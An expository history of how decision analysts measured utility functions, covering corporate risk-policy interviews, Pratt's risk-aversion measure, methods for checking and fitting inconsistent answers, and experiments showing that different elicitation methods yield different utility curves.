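Government advisers usually address many farmers at once. Officer, Halter and Dillon (1967), in *Risk, Utility and the Palatability of Extension Advice to Farmer Groups*, found that risk measurably influenced farmers' decisions, and discussed whether advisers could base recommendations on a utility function for the group. If the farmers differ much, advice based on such a function may be too risky for some and too cautious for others. Farmers can, however, ignore the advice more easily than a company's managers could.

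### Whose utility should guide a company

Spetzler's own study was of a company he called Gamma Industrial, with annual sales of about $2 billion and earnings of $100 million. He interviewed 36 executives, including the president, the vice presidents and 15 managers who reported to them. Each considered 40 hypothetical investments, 20 of $3 million and 20 of $50 million. He asked them to say what would be best for the company rather than describe how they currently decided.

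In one question, an investment would bring a net gain of $5 million if it succeeded and a net loss of $3 million if it failed. Spetzler asked whether the executive would invest if the chance of success was 75 percent. If so, he lowered the chance to 60 percent, and continued until the executive was indifferent. The expected gain is zero when the chance of success is 37.5 percent. An executive who stopped at 60 percent would turn down investments with an expected gain of up to $1.8 million, even though the company could easily survive a $3 million loss.

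To make the probabilities vivid, Spetzler used a disk with adjustable red and green sectors. He told the executives to imagine it spinning, with a single dart deciding the outcome. Some changed their answers considerably when they saw the disk, and others could not have answered without it. A later study of executives, *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, found that managers are quite insensitive to estimates of probability. If so, the disk may have taught Gamma's executives to use probabilities more than it revealed how they already used them. The interviews would then be a poor description of the executives' behavior, though they could still be a tool for improving it.

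Managers in the same company often have very different utility curves, as *Corporate Risk Attitudes* (2022) notes, citing Swalm and Spetzler. This can cost the company money. Suppose one manager has the square-root curve from the worked example and another has a straight line, and each evaluates the gamble [100, 0.5, 0]. The first manager values it at 25 and will sell it for 30. The second values it at 50 and will buy an identical one for 45. After both trades, the company has the same risk as before and is 15 poorer, even though both managers followed expected utility theory.

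One response is to accept each manager's preferences and leave the decision to whoever is in charge. *Corporate Risk Attitudes* cites a 1995 study of oil exploration that recommends interviewing the decision maker and suggests, as a rule of thumb, a risk tolerance of about a quarter of the exploration unit's annual budget. (Risk tolerance is roughly the largest sum for which someone would accept an even chance of winning it or losing half of it.) Under this rule, if a company divides one unit into four equal ones, each has a quarter of the original unit's risk tolerance, although the company can bear as much risk as before.

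Another response is to combine the managers' answers. In a study of a single company, Cramer and Smith took the average as the company's position. Spetzler objected that they had given the same weight to managers at different levels of authority and had never asked whether the group would accept the result as a compromise. He thought the average might still be a reasonable starting point for discussion.

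Spetzler thought that a company's utility function is a policy, so the people who set its other policies should choose it. At Gamma he first looked for a general form of curve to represent each executive's attitude to risk. He tested it by adjusting their answers to fit the curve and asking whether they preferred the adjusted answers to their own. He then interviewed the policy makers again and used the results to open two negotiation sessions. After these sessions, they agreed to adopt a risk policy for a trial period and use it to analyze several major projects.

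Shareholders had no direct part in these interviews. One argument for starting with them is that an investor who owns shares in many companies is hardly affected by the failure of one project. Managers should then maximize the value of the firm and be neutral toward "unsystematic" risks, which investors can diversify away. If so, interviews could not establish the right attitude to such risks, only how far managers were from it. Decision analysts looked to capital markets for a company's interest rate, but they went on interviewing managers about risk.

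Spetzler was right that a company needs a single policy if it wants its decisions to be consistent. His interviews could show the executives how much they disagreed, but not which of them was right. Unlike the curves in earlier experiments, the negotiated curve may not describe any one person's preferences, so neither its shape nor its success would be evidence about whether people maximize expected utility.

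### What practitioners thought of the methods in 1974

The US Army wanted to quantify military judgments, such as the value of different kinds of intelligence, so it commissioned a practical guide from Kneppreth, Gustafson and colleagues (1974). *Techniques for the Assessment of Worth* explains seven methods step by step, using a car purchase as the running example. According to the guide, the first step in any assessment is to decide whose values to measure, and in a large organization even identifying the decision makers may be hard.

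Two of the seven methods use gambles. In one, the interviewer varies the probability until the client is indifferent between the gamble and a sure outcome. The other, which resembles Raiffa's, keeps the probability at one half and varies the sure outcome. For example, a car buyer who will accept anything from 50 to 350 horsepower chooses between an even gamble on those two extremes and a car with 200 horsepower for sure. He prefers the gamble, so the interviewer raises the sure figure until the buyer is indifferent, at 250. On a scale where 50 horsepower is worth 0 to him and 350 is worth 100, 250 is therefore worth 50.

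Kneppreth and colleagues liked these methods because they follow from the axioms and because most real decisions involve risk. But they found the methods slow and difficult, and warned that clients may see the questions as a game and stop taking them seriously. They considered gambles unsuitable for anyone who loves or fears gambling itself. Asking people to rate outcomes on a scale was quicker. It had no basis in the axioms, but published comparisons suggested that it gave similar results.

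Much of the advice from Kneppreth and colleagues is about reducing errors. The interviewer should let the client practice, display probabilities on a wheel or a sliding bar, and ask extra questions whose answers the curve already implies. If the client is indifferent over a range of probabilities, the interviewer should find both ends and use the midpoint. Kneppreth and colleagues concluded that no single method was best for every situation, and recommended trying a method on a small scale first to see whether the client found it acceptable and gave the same answers when asked again.

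They overstated one advantage of the even-chance method. They reasoned that because the probability never changes, any bias in how a client perceives it will be constant and should not affect the scale. The client who gave the better outcome a weight of 0.4 is a counterexample. His utility is linear, so four steps of equal utility between 0 and 100 should each be 25 wide, but his answers of 16, 40 and 64 make them 16, 24, 24 and 36 wide.

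## Consistency checks and curve fitting, 1964 to 1981

The analyst needs a utility for every possible outcome of the client's decision, but an interview with a busy client yields only a handful of answers, which often contradict one another. In Raiffa's procedure, the interviewer drew a smooth curve through the points given by the answers. However, many curves pass through the same few points, and no curve fits contradictory answers.

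A client whose outcomes run from 0 to 100, in thousands of dollars, might find a sure 30 exactly as good as [100, 0.5, 0]. With u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, this means u(30) = 0.5. If the only other thing the analyst knows is that she prefers more money to less, u(60) could be anything between 0.5 and 1. He can narrow this range by asking more questions or by learning her general attitude to risk.

### Pratt's measure of risk aversion

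In 1964 John Pratt of Harvard Business School found a way to measure how risk-averse a utility curve is at any point. The second derivative, u″, measures how fast the slope changes, but it depends on the unit of the scale. Doubling every utility doubles u″ without changing a single preference. Pratt therefore divided it by the slope:

r(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x).

This ratio does not depend on the zero and unit chosen for utility. It is positive where the curve is concave, zero where it is straight and negative where it is convex.

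The ratio also determines the risk premium for small gambles. Suppose a person with wealth x faces an even chance of gaining or losing a small sum t. Her risk premium π then satisfies

u(x − π) = ½u(x + t) + ½u(x − t).

For small t, the left side is approximately u(x) − π × u′(x), and the right side is approximately u(x) + ½t² × u″(x). Setting these equal gives

π ≈ ½t² × r(x).

If r is 0.02 and the gamble is an even chance of gaining or losing 5, the premium is about 0.25, or $250, since the client's units are thousands of dollars.

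Pratt proved that comparisons based on r also hold for large gambles. If one person's r is at least as high as another's at every level of wealth, her premium for every gamble is at least as high as the other's. *Another Type of Risk Aversion* (Zeckhauser and Keeler, 1970) restates a related result, that if r falls as wealth rises, so does the premium for any particular gamble. One would expect this of a person who finds a given loss easier to bear as she gets richer.

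### From an attitude to a family of curves

Suppose the client would give up the same premium to avoid [20, 0.5, 0], [60, 0.5, 40] and [100, 0.5, 80], and says that her wealth never affects how she feels about a gamble of a given size. Then r is a constant, c, and the slope of her curve falls at the constant proportional rate c. A slope that does this is proportional to e^(−cx), so if c is positive the curve is

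u(x) = a − b × e^(−cx),

where a and b only set the zero and the unit. If c is zero, the slope never changes and the curve is a straight line. If c is negative, the curve is again exponential but grows steeper. No other curve has a constant risk premium.

One answer now determines the whole curve. For the client who equates 30 with [100, 0.5, 0], c must be about 0.018, which makes u(60) about 0.79.

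Farquhar mentions another test for a constant attitude to risk, which is whether the lowest price at which a person would sell a gamble always equals the highest price she would pay for it. A seller starts with the gamble and a buyer without it, but this makes no difference to someone whose attitude to risk does not depend on what she has. A person could also fail the test for reasons unrelated to risk. The Rotterdam students, for example, asked more for a mug they owned than others thought it was worth.

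Decreasing risk aversion is compatible with many families of curves. For an interactive computer program, Schlaifer chose a sum of two exponentials:

u(x) = −e^(−ax) − b × e^(−cx), with a > 0 and bc > 0.

For this curve, r(x) is a weighted average of a and c, with weights proportional to a × e^(−ax) and bc × e^(−cx). As x rises, the weight on the larger of a and c shrinks faster, so r moves toward the smaller. For example, with a = 0.04, b = 4 and c = 0.01, r falls from 0.025 at x = 0 to about 0.011 at x = 100. The analyst can find a, b and c from three even-chance gambles with the same spread.

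A client's statement that her risk aversion decreases does not establish that her utility curve is a sum of two exponentials. The later paper *Constant Exchange Risk Properties* supplied a more general risk condition that leads to six kinds of curve, including this one. Spetzler began with a logarithm for his executives and had to add two more parameters before the curve fit well enough.

It is unclear how much the choice of family matters. Klein, Moskowitz and colleagues (1985), in *Simplified Assessment of Single and Multi-Attribute Utility Functions*, cite two studies that disagree. In one, on quality control, the form of the curve had little effect on which inspection plan the analysis recommended. In the other, Keefer and Pollock concluded that the right form was as important as accurate probabilities and utilities. The form probably matters most when the outcomes of the real decision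 lie far from the amounts in the interview, because the formula alone determines the utilities there.

### Answers as constraints

In *The Consistent Assessment and Fairing of Preference Functions* (fairing is a shipbuilder's term for smoothing a curve), Meyer and Pratt (1968) have a decision maker give certainty equivalents for a few simple gambles. He also says over which ranges of wealth he feels averse or attracted to risk, and where the feeling grows or weakens. Without assuming a formula, Meyer and Pratt then check whether any utility function is consistent with all these answers.

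Linear programming, which Davidson and Suppes had used to find utilities for records, can answer this question. The unknowns are the utilities of the sums of money in the interview. Each certainty equivalent gives a linear equation, such as u(30) = 0.5 × u(100) + 0.5 × u(0). Risk aversion gives linear inequalities, because a concave curve cannot be steeper on average from 30 to 100 than it was from 0 to 30. (Decreasing risk aversion is harder to express in this way, because it restricts the ratios between slopes.)

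Suppose the client with u(30) = 0.5 also says that she is risk-averse over the whole range. Her curve is then concave, so between 30 and 100 it cannot dip below the straight line that joins its points at those two amounts. At 60 the line has a height of

0.5 + 0.5 × (60 − 30)/(100 − 30) = 0.714.

So u(60) is at least 0.714. If she also says she prefers [100, 0.7, 0] to a sure 60, she implies u(60) is less than 0.7, and no utility curve can fit all her answers.

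Any two of her three statements are compatible, so the contradiction does not show which one is wrong. She could withdraw the last preference. She could decide that she is attracted to risk at the top of the range, so that her curve is steeper from 60 to 100 than from 30 to 60. Or she could raise her certainty equivalent for the even gamble from 30 to 34, which lowers the bound on u(60) to just under 0.7. Few people know their certainty equivalents to within 4 parts in 100, so people whose preferences nearly fit the theory will often fail a strict consistency test.

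Bradley and Frey (1975), in *Bounds for Preference Function Assessment*, used similar mathematics to prevent contradictions. They took a consistent set of answers and calculated the range in which the next answer must fall to be consistent with them. They did this for both probabilities and certainty equivalents, with and without assuming risk aversion.

The table applies this to the same client before she has answered any question about the sure 60. The analyst plans to ask her either for the probability p that makes [100, p, 0] as good as a sure 60 or for her certainty equivalent for [100, 0.8, 0].

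| | Any increasing curve | Risk-averse curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 0.5 to 1 | 0.714 to 1 |
| Certainty equivalent | 30 to 100 | 48 to 72 |

If she gives 60 as her certainty equivalent, the ranges for later questions shrink quickly. A risk-averse person with u(30) = 0.5 and u(60) = 0.8 must have a certainty equivalent between 39 and 45 for [100, 0.65, 0].

The analyst can sometimes use the bounds to settle the real decision before he has found the curve. If the client must choose between a sure 60 and [100, 0.65, 0], he can recommend the 60 after her first answer, because every risk-averse curve through u(30) = 0.5 gives it a utility of at least 0.714, compared with 0.65 for the gamble. Hammond proposed a method that can avoid finding the curve when there are only a few options. As Farquhar describes it, the analyst graphs the cumulative probabilities of two options and examines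 how the graphs cross. This pattern and the client's general attitude to risk may be enough to rank the options.

Farquhar thought Bradley and Frey's bounds were helpful for avoiding inconsistent answers in interviews run by computer. But the bounds could also hide a failure of the theory. If the program rejects every answer outside the permitted range, the client's final answers will be consistent whatever her preferences are, so their consistency is no evidence that she maximizes expected utility.

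### Answers as noisy measurements

Melvin Novick, who worked on educational measurement at the University of Iowa, and the British statistician Dennis Lindley expected a person's answers to contradict one another. In *Fixed-State Assessment of Utility Functions* (1979), they asked more questions than they needed and fitted the utilities that came closest to all the answers. Surveyors handle measurement errors similarly, measuring more angles than the map requires and adjusting them all to fit.

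They used a probability equivalence method and wanted utilities for educational outcomes, such as a student's grade point average. The outcomes, from worst to best, are x₀, x₁ and so on up to x_(N+1). For each outcome between the two extremes, the person states the probability pᵢ that makes it as good as a gamble between its two neighbors, [x_(i+1), pᵢ, x_(i−1)]. This gives

u(xᵢ) = pᵢ × u(x_(i+1)) + (1 − pᵢ) × u(x_(i−1)).

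There are N such equations for N unknown utilities. Rearranging one of them shows how to solve them all:

u(x_(i+1)) − u(xᵢ) = [(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ] × [u(xᵢ) − u(x_(i−1))].

Each step in utility is a known multiple of the step before. Suppose another client finds 30 as good as [60, 0.625, 0], and 60 as good as [100, 0.6, 30]. If the step from 0 to 30 counts as 1, the step from 30 to 60 is 0.375/0.625 = 0.6, and the step from 60 to 100 is two-thirds of that, or 0.4. The steps add up to 2, so u(30) = 1/2 = 0.5 and u(60) = 1.6/2 = 0.8.

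These two answers cannot contradict each other. The analyst therefore asks an extra question, such as which probability makes [100, q, 0] as good as 30. The answer should be 0.5, but suppose the client says 0.6. Novick, Chuang and Dekeyrel (1979), in *Local and Regional Coherence Utility Assessment Procedures*, preferred such questions to the midpoint check, where a client can easily see that she should repeat an earlier answer.

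Novick and Lindley fitted the utilities by converting each probability p to its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and minimizing the sum of squared differences between the stated and fitted log-odds. On this scale, a difference of 0.05 in probability matters more near 0 or 1 than in the middle, as it did in Grayson's interviews, so the fitted curve stays closer to the answers near 0 and 1. The table shows the best fit for the client's three answers.

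| Question | Stated probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or [60, p, 0] | 0.625 | 0.67 |
| 60 or [100, p, 30] | 0.6 | 0.62 |
| 30 or [100, p, 0] | 0.6 | 0.55 |

The fitted utilities are about 0.55 for 30 and 0.83 for 60. The method spreads the disagreement over all three answers, so none of the fitted probabilities matches one the client stated.

Mayekawa (1981), in *Fixed State Utility Scaling*, examined whether the fitting method affects the utility curve. Seventeen Iowa students each gave 14 probabilities concerning grade point averages from 0 to 4, twice the number needed to find the seven unknown utilities. Mayekawa fitted each student's answers in six ways, varying the scale for the errors and the assumptions about their distribution. The six curves were nearly the same for almost every student, and differed most where all of them fitted poorly. The statistical model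 also produced a band of uncertainty around each curve, which a hand-drawn curve does not have.

The curves could be wrong even though the six methods agree, because all six treat a student's inconsistencies as random errors around one true set of utilities. A student who likes certainty will demand too high a probability in every question that offers a sure outcome, and averaging more such answers will not remove the bias. Novick and colleagues recognized that gambles between neighboring outcomes and gambles between the extremes might produce different systematic biases. Combining both kinds in one fit helps only to the extent that these biases happen to offset each other.

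### Showing people what their answers imply

Novick and colleagues reported that people are "almost always incoherent" but readily try to resolve their contradictions once they know about them. They also thought people find it hard to adjust their answers without help. So they designed two computer procedures that work out the implications of a few answers at a time and let the person revise those answers. The procedures ran on the same Iowa system that fitted the least-squares curves.

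The program usually asked the person to choose between options rather than state a probability outright. It set the chance of the better prize at 0.1, then 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and so on, closing in from both ends until the person was nearly indifferent. Novick and colleagues wanted to reduce anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a starting number, which Lichtenstein and Slovic had used to explain preference reversals. They hoped the extreme starting values would lose their influence by the time the choice became difficult, but acknowledged that they had not yet tested this.

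In the regional coherence procedure, the person answers two questions about neighboring outcomes. If the answers are 0.625 and 0.6, as in the example above, the program calculates that the person should also be indifferent between 30 and [100, 0.5, 0], and between 60 and [100, 0.8, 0]. It then displays all four comparisons together. If the person disagrees with any of them, they can change two probabilities at a time until all four seem right.

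The local coherence procedure starts from a single answer. In Novick and colleagues' example, a student is indifferent between a sure grade average of 3.0 and the gamble [4.0, 0.75, 1.0], so the utility of 3.0 is 0.75 when 1.0 has utility 0 and 4.0 has utility 1. The program then displays two gambles, [4.0, 0.19, 1.0] and [3.0, 0.25, 1.0]. Their expected utilities are 0.19 and 0.25 × 0.75, which are equal apart from rounding, so the student should be indifferent between them too. If not, the student changes the original 0.75 and the program recalculates the second pair, until both comparisons seem right.

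In the second pair, both chances of doing better than 1.0 are a quarter of what they were in the first, so neither option is certain. The procedure therefore tests for the certainty effect, the tendency to give a sure outcome more weight than the theory allows. But a student with this tendency may find that no number satisfies both comparisons. Suppose the student still needs a 0.75 chance of 4.0 to give up the sure 3.0, but is indifferent between [3.0, 0.25, 1.0] and [4.0, 0.16, 1.0]. The first judgment gives 3.0 a utility of 0.75 and the second gives it 0.64. The program can detect the conflict, but it can adjust only one number, so any number the student chooses will misrepresent at least one judgment.

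Novick and colleagues were Bayesian statisticians, so they stated their expectations of the procedures as probabilities. They gave a probability of 0.8 that both would be useful and would largely eliminate anchoring. They expected beginners to prefer the regional procedure (0.6) and experienced users to prefer the local one (0.7), though perhaps only if the users were professional statisticians. Farquhar later quoted their favorable opinion of the local procedure, but in 1979 that opinion was a forecast for an experiment they were still preparing.

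### Mistakes to correct or noise to average

When a client's answers contradict each other, the analyst can treat the contradiction as a mistake and ask her to reconsider, or treat it as noise and fit a curve to all the answers. Asking her to reconsider is better if she has made a mistake she would correct at once, such as misreading a gamble, because including that answer would distort the whole fitted curve. But if she doesn't know her preferences to within 5 percentage points, pressing her to choose between 0.6 and 0.65 will not make her any surer, and a fitted curve with an error band represents her preferences more accurately.

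Neither consistency checks nor curve fitting suits a contradiction that recurs every time. If someone consistently favors certainty, her contradictory answers are neither slips nor random variation around a utility function. The analyst can partly distinguish these cases by asking the question again in different words before showing her the contradiction. A slip should disappear, random variation should move the answer in either direction, and a systematic preference should persist.

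An analyst can also combine the two approaches. Novick and colleagues planned to let people revise a few answers at a time and then fit a curve to the result, though they gave only a 0.6 probability that the fitting would still be useful. Klein and colleagues treated statements about risk attitude as constraints and certainty equivalents as noisy data. They searched for the sum of exponentials that came closest to the certainty equivalents without violating the stated attitudes. If the attitudes contradicted one another, no sum of exponentials could satisfy them all. Treating the two kinds of answer differently seems sensible if people know their general attitudes better than their exact certainty equivalents, but a client who calls herself risk-averse because it sounds prudent will get a concave curve even if her certainty equivalents imply a different shape.

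A more serious objection is that analysts who press for consistency may create the preference they report. Farquhar cites the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, who argued that analysts unavoidably influence the result by how they frame the problem and ask for answers, and may even change what the client values. Consistent answers are weak evidence against this, since a client can produce them by following a convenient rule. The analyst also cannot count on the client to accept only good revisions. Novick and colleagues found people eager to resolve contradictions, but the psychologist Amos Tversky found that people whose choices showed the certainty effect mostly refused to change them.

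The objection matters less for advice than for measurement. A client may come to the interview with no settled preference between a sure 60 and [100, 0.7, 0], and form one only when she sees what her other answers imply. If she still holds it a week later and can give her reasons, an adviser can reasonably use it. An experimenter testing whether people maximize expected utility has to analyze the answers they gave first, because the later ones were revised to fit the theory.

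## Evidence that different methods give different utilities, 1974 to 1989

If a person maximizes expected utility, every valid method of measuring the utility function must give the same curve, apart from the arbitrary zero and unit. The curve should not depend on whether the interviewer asks for a matching sum or a matching probability, or uses even chances or long odds. People cannot state their preferences exactly, so the curves may differ by small random amounts. But if one method regularly gives a higher curve than another, people don't maximize expected utility, or the way of asking changes the answer, or both.

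Preference reversals had already shown that the prices people put on gambles can contradict their choices between them. From 1974 on, several researchers compared the methods that analysts were using to advise clients.

### The sure $45

Farquhar describes an experiment by Amos Tversky in which many people preferred $45 for sure to the gamble [$100, 1/2, $0]. They also preferred [$100, 1/20, $0] to [$45, 1/10, $0].

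Set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. Anyone who maximizes expected utility and takes the sure $45 must have

u($45) > 1/2.

Anyone who prefers [$100, 1/20, $0] to [$45, 1/10, $0] must have 1/20 > 1/10 × u($45), and therefore

u($45) < 1/2.

No utility function satisfies both. The second pair of options is the first pair with every chance of winning divided by ten, which should not affect the choice. An analyst would conclude that $45 is worth more than half as much to these people as $100 when using a standard-gamble method, but less than half as much when using a paired-gamble method.

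Tversky blamed the certainty effect, the extra weight that people give to a sure outcome. He also let the people whose choices had contradicted the theory revise them. Most were mildly embarrassed, but very few wanted to change anything, so the choices were probably not careless mistakes.

Maurice Allais had made a similar point in 1952 with larger sums. His first choice is between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. His second is between a 10 percent chance of $5 million and an 11 percent chance of $1 million, with nothing otherwise. Taking the sure million in the first choice implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and taking the chance of $5 million in the second implies the reverse. *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed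 Violations* (Machina, 1985) reviews a series of experiments in which this contradictory pair of answers was the most common.

People also contradict themselves when neither option is certain. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) found that 86 percent of their subjects preferred [$3,000, 0.9, $0] to [$6,000, 0.45, $0], while 73 percent preferred [$6,000, 0.001, $0] to [$3,000, 0.002, $0]. In both pairs, the chance of the smaller prize is twice that of the larger one, so the first preference implies that u($3,000) is more than half of u($6,000), and the second implies that it is less.

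Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory can explain all these choices. It assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and replace each probability with a decision weight. Suppose a person's utility is linear in money, but he treats a probability of 0.5 as 0.42. The even chance of $100 is then worth $42 to him, so he takes the sure $45. If he overweights 1/20 and 1/10 by the same proportion, he still prefers a 1/20 chance of $100 to a 1/10 chance of $45.

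A person might instead like certainty for its own sake. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility theory described choices well when no outcome was close to certain, but failed near certainty for about 40 percent of their subjects. Their data contradicted prospect theory's decision weights and best fitted a direct preference for certainty. But none of the four gambles in Kahneman and Tversky's result was certain, so such a preference can't by itself explain that result, and the name "certainty effect" may cover more than one tendency.

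### Curves that shift with the probability

The interviewers of the 1960s often used only gambles with even chances, assuming that any other probability would give the same utility curve. Karmarkar (1974) tested this assumption in *The effect of probabilities on the subjective evaluation of lotteries*.

The method he examined works like Raiffa's midpoint chaining, except that the interviewer may use any fixed probability p instead of an even chance. If u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, the person's certainty equivalent for [$100, p, $0] has a utility of p.

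Machina reports that for three of Karmarkar's four subjects, the curve rose markedly whenever Karmarkar used a higher probability. The fourth subject's curves for probabilities of 0.75 and 0.9 were both above the curve for 0.5, but they crossed each other once. Those two curves were close together, so the crossing may just reflect the usual randomness in people's answers.

Distorted probabilities would produce this pattern. For example, a person might have linear utility but treat 0.25 as 0.35, 0.5 as 0.5 and 0.75 as 0.65. The last column of the table comes from continuing the chain for one more round and joining the points with straight lines.

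| Probability used throughout | Certainty equivalent for [$100, p, $0] | Utility the analyst gives that sum | Utility of $50 on the finished curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $35 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | $50 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | $65 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The same person looks attracted to risk in one interview, neutral in another and averse to it in a third. Only the interview with even chances gives the right curve, and only because this person happens to treat a probability of 0.5 correctly.

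Machina showed that the shifting curves are closely related to Tversky's choices. Suppose a person finds $40 exactly as good as [$100, 1/2, $0], so that u($40) = 0.5. The gambles [$40, 1/2, $0] and [$100, 1/4, $0] then both have an expected utility of 0.25, and should have the same certainty equivalent. These gambles are the sure $40 and the even chance of $100, each with the chance of winning halved. But someone who behaves like Tversky's subjects will prefer the gamble on $100 and give it the higher certainty equivalent. An analyst who uses even chances assigns a utility of 0.25 to the lower certainty equivalent, and one who uses p = 1/4 assigns it to the higher one, so the curve for 1/4 is lower at that point.

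Machina did not think such people were making mistakes about probability. In his theory, a person ranks small changes to any gamble as an expected utility maximizer would, but the utility function that describes these rankings differs from one gamble to another. He proposed that the function becomes more concave as the gamble gets better, so a person who is sure of a million is more cautious than a person who will probably get nothing. This one assumption implies Allais's pattern, Kahneman and Tversky's, and Karmarkar's. If it is correct, the client has no single utility function for an analyst to find.

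Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville made the same comparison in a study they first circulated in 1982, and their results were less consistent than those from Karmarkar's four subjects. For most of their subjects, the curve for p = 1/4 was below the curve for p = 1/2 at the height where they compared them, as Karmarkar would have predicted. But the curve for p = 3/4 was above the curve for p = 1/2 as often as below it.

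They also noticed that the curve for 1/2 tended to be relatively high for people who were averse to risk and relatively low for people who liked it. Machina suspected this was partly an artifact, because McCord and de Neufville had classified people by the shape of the curve for 1/2. If a few careless answers made someone's curve for 1/2 too high, the same answers put that person in the risk-averse group, and the other two curves then looked low by comparison.

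The range of outcomes in a question can matter as well as the probability. In 1980 Roman Krzysztofowicz and Lucien Duckstein drew attention to this problem in questions that span a wide range. Suppose a client's utility is linear from 0 to 100, but each probability she states is shifted a quarter of the way toward 0.5. Asked for the probability that makes [100, p, 0] as good as 30, she says 0.35 instead of 0.3. An analyst using narrower ranges would ask her to match 30 with [60, p, 0] and 60 with [100, p, 0]. She would say 0.5 and 0.575, which together give 30 a utility of 0.5 × 0.575, or about 0.29. The same shift makes the measured utility of 30 too high with the wide range and slightly too low with the narrower ones.

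In *Lottery Equivalents* (1986), McCord and de Neufville wrote that the drawbacks of the conventional methods included constantly changing ranges and dependence on probability. They also objected that chaining can magnify an early bias. Midpoint chaining has all these faults, since each answer sets the range for the next question.

### Five decisions that should not matter

In *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions* (1981), John Hershey, Howard Kunreuther and Paul Schoemaker sorted 28 published utility curves by the method used to produce them. The curves were among those from which Fishburn and Kochenberger had concluded that the most common shape was convex for losses and concave for gains. In the table, "target" is the point at which Fishburn and Kochenberger split each curve, usually zero.

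| | Certainty equivalence (17 curves) | Probability equivalence (11 curves) |
|---|---|---|
| Convex below the target | 16 | 2 |
| Concave below the target | 1 | 9 |
| Concave above the target | 13 | 3 |
| Convex above the target | 4 | 8 |

Almost all the curves with the famous shape came from certainty equivalence, and most of the curves from probability equivalence had the opposite shape. But the studies had also used the two methods on different people. Most of the probability equivalence curves belonged to Grayson's oil operators, whose attitudes to risk may have differed from those of the executives and farmers in other studies. The table is a good reason not to pool the curves, but it is not enough to conclude that the method caused the difference.

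Hershey and colleagues then listed five decisions an analyst must make before asking the first question. According to expected utility theory, none of them should affect the utility curve.

| Decision | Two versions that should give the same curve |
|---|---|
| What the client states | A matching sum, or a matching probability |
| Which probabilities and amounts to use | Even chances, or chances of 30 and 70 percent |
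| Whether to mix gains and losses | Gambles between −$1,000 and $1,000, or separate gambles for gains and for losses |
| Whether the client takes on a risk or gives one up | Exchanging a sure gift for a gamble, or selling a gamble |
| How to describe the choice | Abstract gambles, or a concrete story with the same sums and chances |

*Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* (1982), the published version, showed with experiments that each of these decisions can change the result. People generally appeared more risk-seeking under certainty equivalence than under probability equivalence. That agrees with the older curves for losses but not for gains, where the curves from probability equivalence were mostly convex. The disagreement is another sign that differences between the people or the questions had affected the older comparison.

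In the selling-price method, a client gives up a risk rather than taking one on, and Hershey and colleagues expected inertia to affect the price. Someone inclined to keep whatever he has will ask a high price for a gamble he owns, and will also be slow to exchange a sure sum he has been given for a gamble. He will therefore appear to like risk when an analyst buys gambles from him, and to avoid it when an analyst offers him gambles in exchange for sure gifts.

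Hershey and colleagues concluded that it is difficult to speak of *the* utility function for a person. Analysts had studied biases in people's probability judgments for years, and Hershey and colleagues wanted an equally systematic theory of how people arrive at the answers that analysts use to construct utilities.

### Asking the question backwards

To find out whether the method changes the measured utility, an experimenter has to use both methods on the same person and the same gamble. Hershey and Schoemaker did this in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985).

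Suppose a person says that $80 is as good as [$200, 0.5, $0]. Later, the experimenter asks which probability p makes [$200, p, $0] as good as $80. This reverses the earlier question, so the answer should be 0.5. The experimenter can also ask for the probability first and the sum afterward.

A person who distorts probabilities should pass this test as easily as anyone else. Let w(p) be the weight he gives to a probability p, and set u($0) = 0. His two answers imply

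u($80) = w(0.5) × u($200) and u($80) = w(p) × u($200),

so w(p) = w(0.5). As long as a higher probability always gets a higher weight, p must be 0.5. The shape of u doesn't matter either. In fact the test requires very little. If a person always prefers a better chance of $200 to a worse one, and has a stable ranking of the options, only one value of p can make the gamble exactly as good as $80. A person with preferences of the kind Machina described would pass too.

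Hershey and Schoemaker ran four experiments, covering gains and losses and both orders of questioning, and found serious inconsistencies in all four. The size of the inconsistencies depended strongly on whether the outcomes were gains or losses and on the attitude to risk that the person's first answer suggested.

This result is harder to account for than Tversky's or Karmarkar's. Their subjects violated the independence axiom, but a theorist can drop that axiom and still suppose that people have definite preferences between gambles. In the 1985 experiments, people gave conflicting answers about the same pair of options, so either they had no settled preference about that pair or at least one of the two questions failed to reveal it.

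### Four explanations and what they predict

Hershey and Schoemaker prefer to explain the difference by a shift in the reference point. When an experimenter fixes the sure sum at $100 and varies the probability, the person may start to think of the $100 as already his. The gamble [$200, p, $0] then looks like a chance to gain another $100 or lose the $100 he has. Because losses weigh more than gains, he demands a better chance of winning. In a certainty equivalence question he has to find the sure sum himself, so he is less likely to use it as his reference point.

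For example, take a person who values money linearly but feels losses twice as strongly as gains. He gives $100 as his certainty equivalent for [$200, 0.5, $0]. When the experimenter turns the question around, he is indifferent if

p × 100 = 2 × (1 − p) × 100,

which gives p = 2/3 instead of 0.5. The probability question makes him look averse to risk, although his certainty equivalent showed no aversion at all. The same reasoning applies to losses. If he has to choose between a sure loss of $100 and [$0, p, −$200], and takes the sure loss as his reference point, he again says 2/3.

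Another possible cause is anchoring, which Farquhar warned could especially distort the results of probability questions and midpoint chaining. Research on probability judgments had found that people who begin with a middle value tend to stay too close to it. Anchoring, unlike a shift in the reference point, can push the answer up or down, depending on where the person starts.

The next table shows how the predictions differ for a person with linear utility. The experimenter first asks for his certainty equivalent for [$200, p, $0] and then asks which probability makes the gamble as good as the sum he named. The anchoring row assumes that he starts from 0.5 and moves only three quarters of the way to his true answer.

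| Explanation | Answer if p was 0.1 | Answer if p was 0.5 | Answer if p was 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted probabilities alone | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Sure sum as the reference point | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Anchoring on 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

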